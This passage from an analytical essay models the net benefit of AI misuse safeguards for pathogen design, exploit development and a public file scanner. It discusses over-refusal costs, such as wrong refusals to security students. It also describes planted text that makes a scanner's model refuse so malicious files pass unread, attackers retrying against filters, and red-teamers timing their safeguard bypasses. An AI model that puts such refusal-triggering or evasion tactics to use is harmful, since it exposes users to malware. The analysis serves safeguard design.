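Rearranging the break-even condition this way separates what a developer can improve, mainly r/f, from the number of attackers and the harm they could do. Anderljung and Hazell don't include losses from refusals that attackers trigger on purpose, and no published work appears to estimate all three parts of the calculation.

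### Three sets of assumptions

All the inputs below are assumptions, some based on measurements and others on guesses. The pathogen column covers every request people send to hosted models, the exploit column covers only requests about exploits, and the last column covers files submitted to a public scanner.

| Input | Pathogen design | Exploit development | Public file scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
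| p, malicious share | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| r, share of those blocked | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| s, equal help elsewhere | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| H, harm averted | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| f, false-positive rate | 0.05% | 12% | 0.05% |
| C, cost of a wrong refusal | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| t, trigger attempts per request | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| q, success rate of attempts | – | – | 4% |
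| o, chance of failing open | – | – | 100% |
| L, loss when that happens | – | – | $10,000 |
| **Net benefit per request** | **+4.25 cents** | **+81 cents** | **−35.5 cents** |

### Pathogen design

The value of H is based on Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considered a future AI system that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimated that, without safeguards, such a system would raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. If people send a trillion requests a year and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, there are 10 million malicious requests, with an average harm of $10,000 per request.

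The guess for p has almost no effect on the result. If twice as many requests were malicious but the annual harm stayed the same, H would halve and the gain would not change.

H is the input most likely to turn the restriction's net gain into a loss, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. The restriction breaks even when H is about $1,050, or $10.5 billion a year. Righetti's range for the annual harm runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and at the low end the restriction produces a tiny loss. With the older classifier's false-positive rate of 0.38%, the break-even point rises to $80 billion a year, which is close to his central estimate.

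H was probably far lower for mid-2025 models, since novices with access to them did no better at the central laboratory tasks than novices without access in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing those results. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

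The restriction would also do more harm than good if C, the average cost of a wrong refusal, rose above $95. For example, if 1 wrong refusal in 100 delayed a vaccine project at a cost of $10,000 and the rest still cost $10, C would be about $110.

An earlier survey of 46 experts seems to support a more optimistic view of safeguards, but it can't be used to measure the effect of refusals alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards, the forecast fell to 0.4%, a cut of about nine-tenths in the added risk. Those safeguards included a requirement to keep the leading models' parameters private and a law making DNA suppliers screen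 their customers and orders, so the experts were considering a world with a small s and an extra barrier outside the model.

### Exploit development

The 12% false-positive rate is roughly the rate at which models refused the students in the study by Campbell and colleagues. The $10 cost is ten minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour, and H is a guess.

Few substitutes are exactly as good as the restricted model, so s is better understood as the share of that model's help that attackers recover. In the earlier example of switching, the success rate was 14% with the restricted model, 12% with the substitute and 5% with neither. The substitute therefore recovers seven of the nine percentage points that the restricted model adds, which makes s about 78%.

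If the next open-weight model were a slightly better substitute, succeeding 13% of the time, attackers would recover eight of the nine points, and a gain of 81 cents per request would become a loss of 19 cents. The restriction breaks even when the substitute succeeds about 12.8% of the time. A restriction that was worthwhile when the developer introduced it can therefore become harmful within months, even if the filter and its users stay the same.

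The developer can't control s but can reduce f. If it cut wrong refusals to 1%, the restriction would be worthwhile as long as the substitute succeeded less than 13.9% of the time. If f were instead 22.7%, the rate the students encountered in vulnerability assessment, the restriction would lose 25 cents per request even if the substitute succeeded no more often than it does now.

A better estimate of H would require much more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The AI of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The value of s used above reflects only the chance of success, so it would understate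 the benefit of a refusal that discourages someone from attacking at all or makes each attack take longer.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The nine security experts who supplied estimates for one of the models disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

### A scanner reading hostile files

Some people who submit files to a public scanner are criminals who want a model to explain malware so that they can adapt it. Refusing them is worth 4.5 cents per file under these assumptions. If the scanner fails open, it passes the files that the model refuses to read, so wrongly refusing harmless files costs nothing. Refusals triggered by planted text cost 40 cents per file, although only 1 file in 1,000 contains such text and only 4% of those attempts succeed. Plain weapons text stopped GPT-5.2 at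 roughly that rate in the tests by Li and colleagues. L, the expected loss from each malicious file that passes unread, is $10,000, assuming that one in ten of these files also escapes every other check and does $100,000 of damage.

The chance of failing open, o, reverses the sign. If the scanner always fails closed, the 40-cent loss disappears but somebody has to clear the held files. If clearing one costs K, the bill per file scanned is about

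(f + t·q)·K.

If an analyst spends two hours on each held file, K is $120 and the bill is 6.5 cents, so the scanner loses 2 cents per file instead of 35.5. If automatic checks can clear nine out of ten held files at almost no cost, K falls to $12 and the scanner gains nearly 4 cents per file. At that K, its gains and losses balance if it fails open after about one refusal in ten.

Failing closed makes t more important, because an attacker can add harmless files to the queue. With K at $12, planted text would have to appear in about 8% of all files before the restriction did more harm than good. But if a strict classifier raised q to 52%, as in the earlier example of a commercial product, 1 file in 160 would be enough.

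When a company scans only its own files, p is practically zero because its staff are not asking for help with an attack. The restriction therefore gives the company no benefit to offset these costs. Failing closed can reduce the company's loss from 40 cents per file to under 1 cent, but only a less restricted model could remove it.

### What the account leaves out

Attackers adapt, so r depends on their behavior as well as on the filter. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Making the filter stricter may increase r at first, but it may also increase q by making refusals easier to trigger, and s by giving attackers more reason to look for a substitute. Honest users usually have less reason to adapt. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on the use of AI in scientific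 peer review, warns that sophisticated people may get around a control while ordinary users still face its false positives.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for persistence by measuring time. Paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how long they need for each harmful answer, including time lost to account bans. The developer then estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend that long, and multiplies the number of attempts a year by the average chance of success and the damage from a success. This is more realistic than a single r, though Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It also leaves out the harm from wrong refusals, so a developer could use it to argue that a model is safe enough but not that a restriction does more good than harm.

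The account also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In the pathogen case, a trillion requests a year would produce 500 million wrong refusals, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected gain of $47.5 billion is much larger, but it is spread over everyone who might catch the disease, while biologists would probably bear a large part of the cost. In the scanner case, the people who install a missed file lose their passwords, and the developer that set the filter may never find out.

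Some harms are too rare to estimate well. Righetti compared several sources on the average number of people an epidemic kills, and most put it between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Much of H therefore depends on events with hardly any evidence. The US government's budget office has faced the same problem with rules against terrorism. The Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test* reports that the office leaves nearly all homeland security rules out of its annual totals because judgments about the likelihood and severity of a future attack are conjectural.

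A developer that cannot estimate H can still publish the value at which its restriction breaks even. In the pathogen case, this is about 1,200 expected deaths a year at Righetti's value per life. Biologists and security experts could then debate whether the model would cause that many deaths without the restriction.
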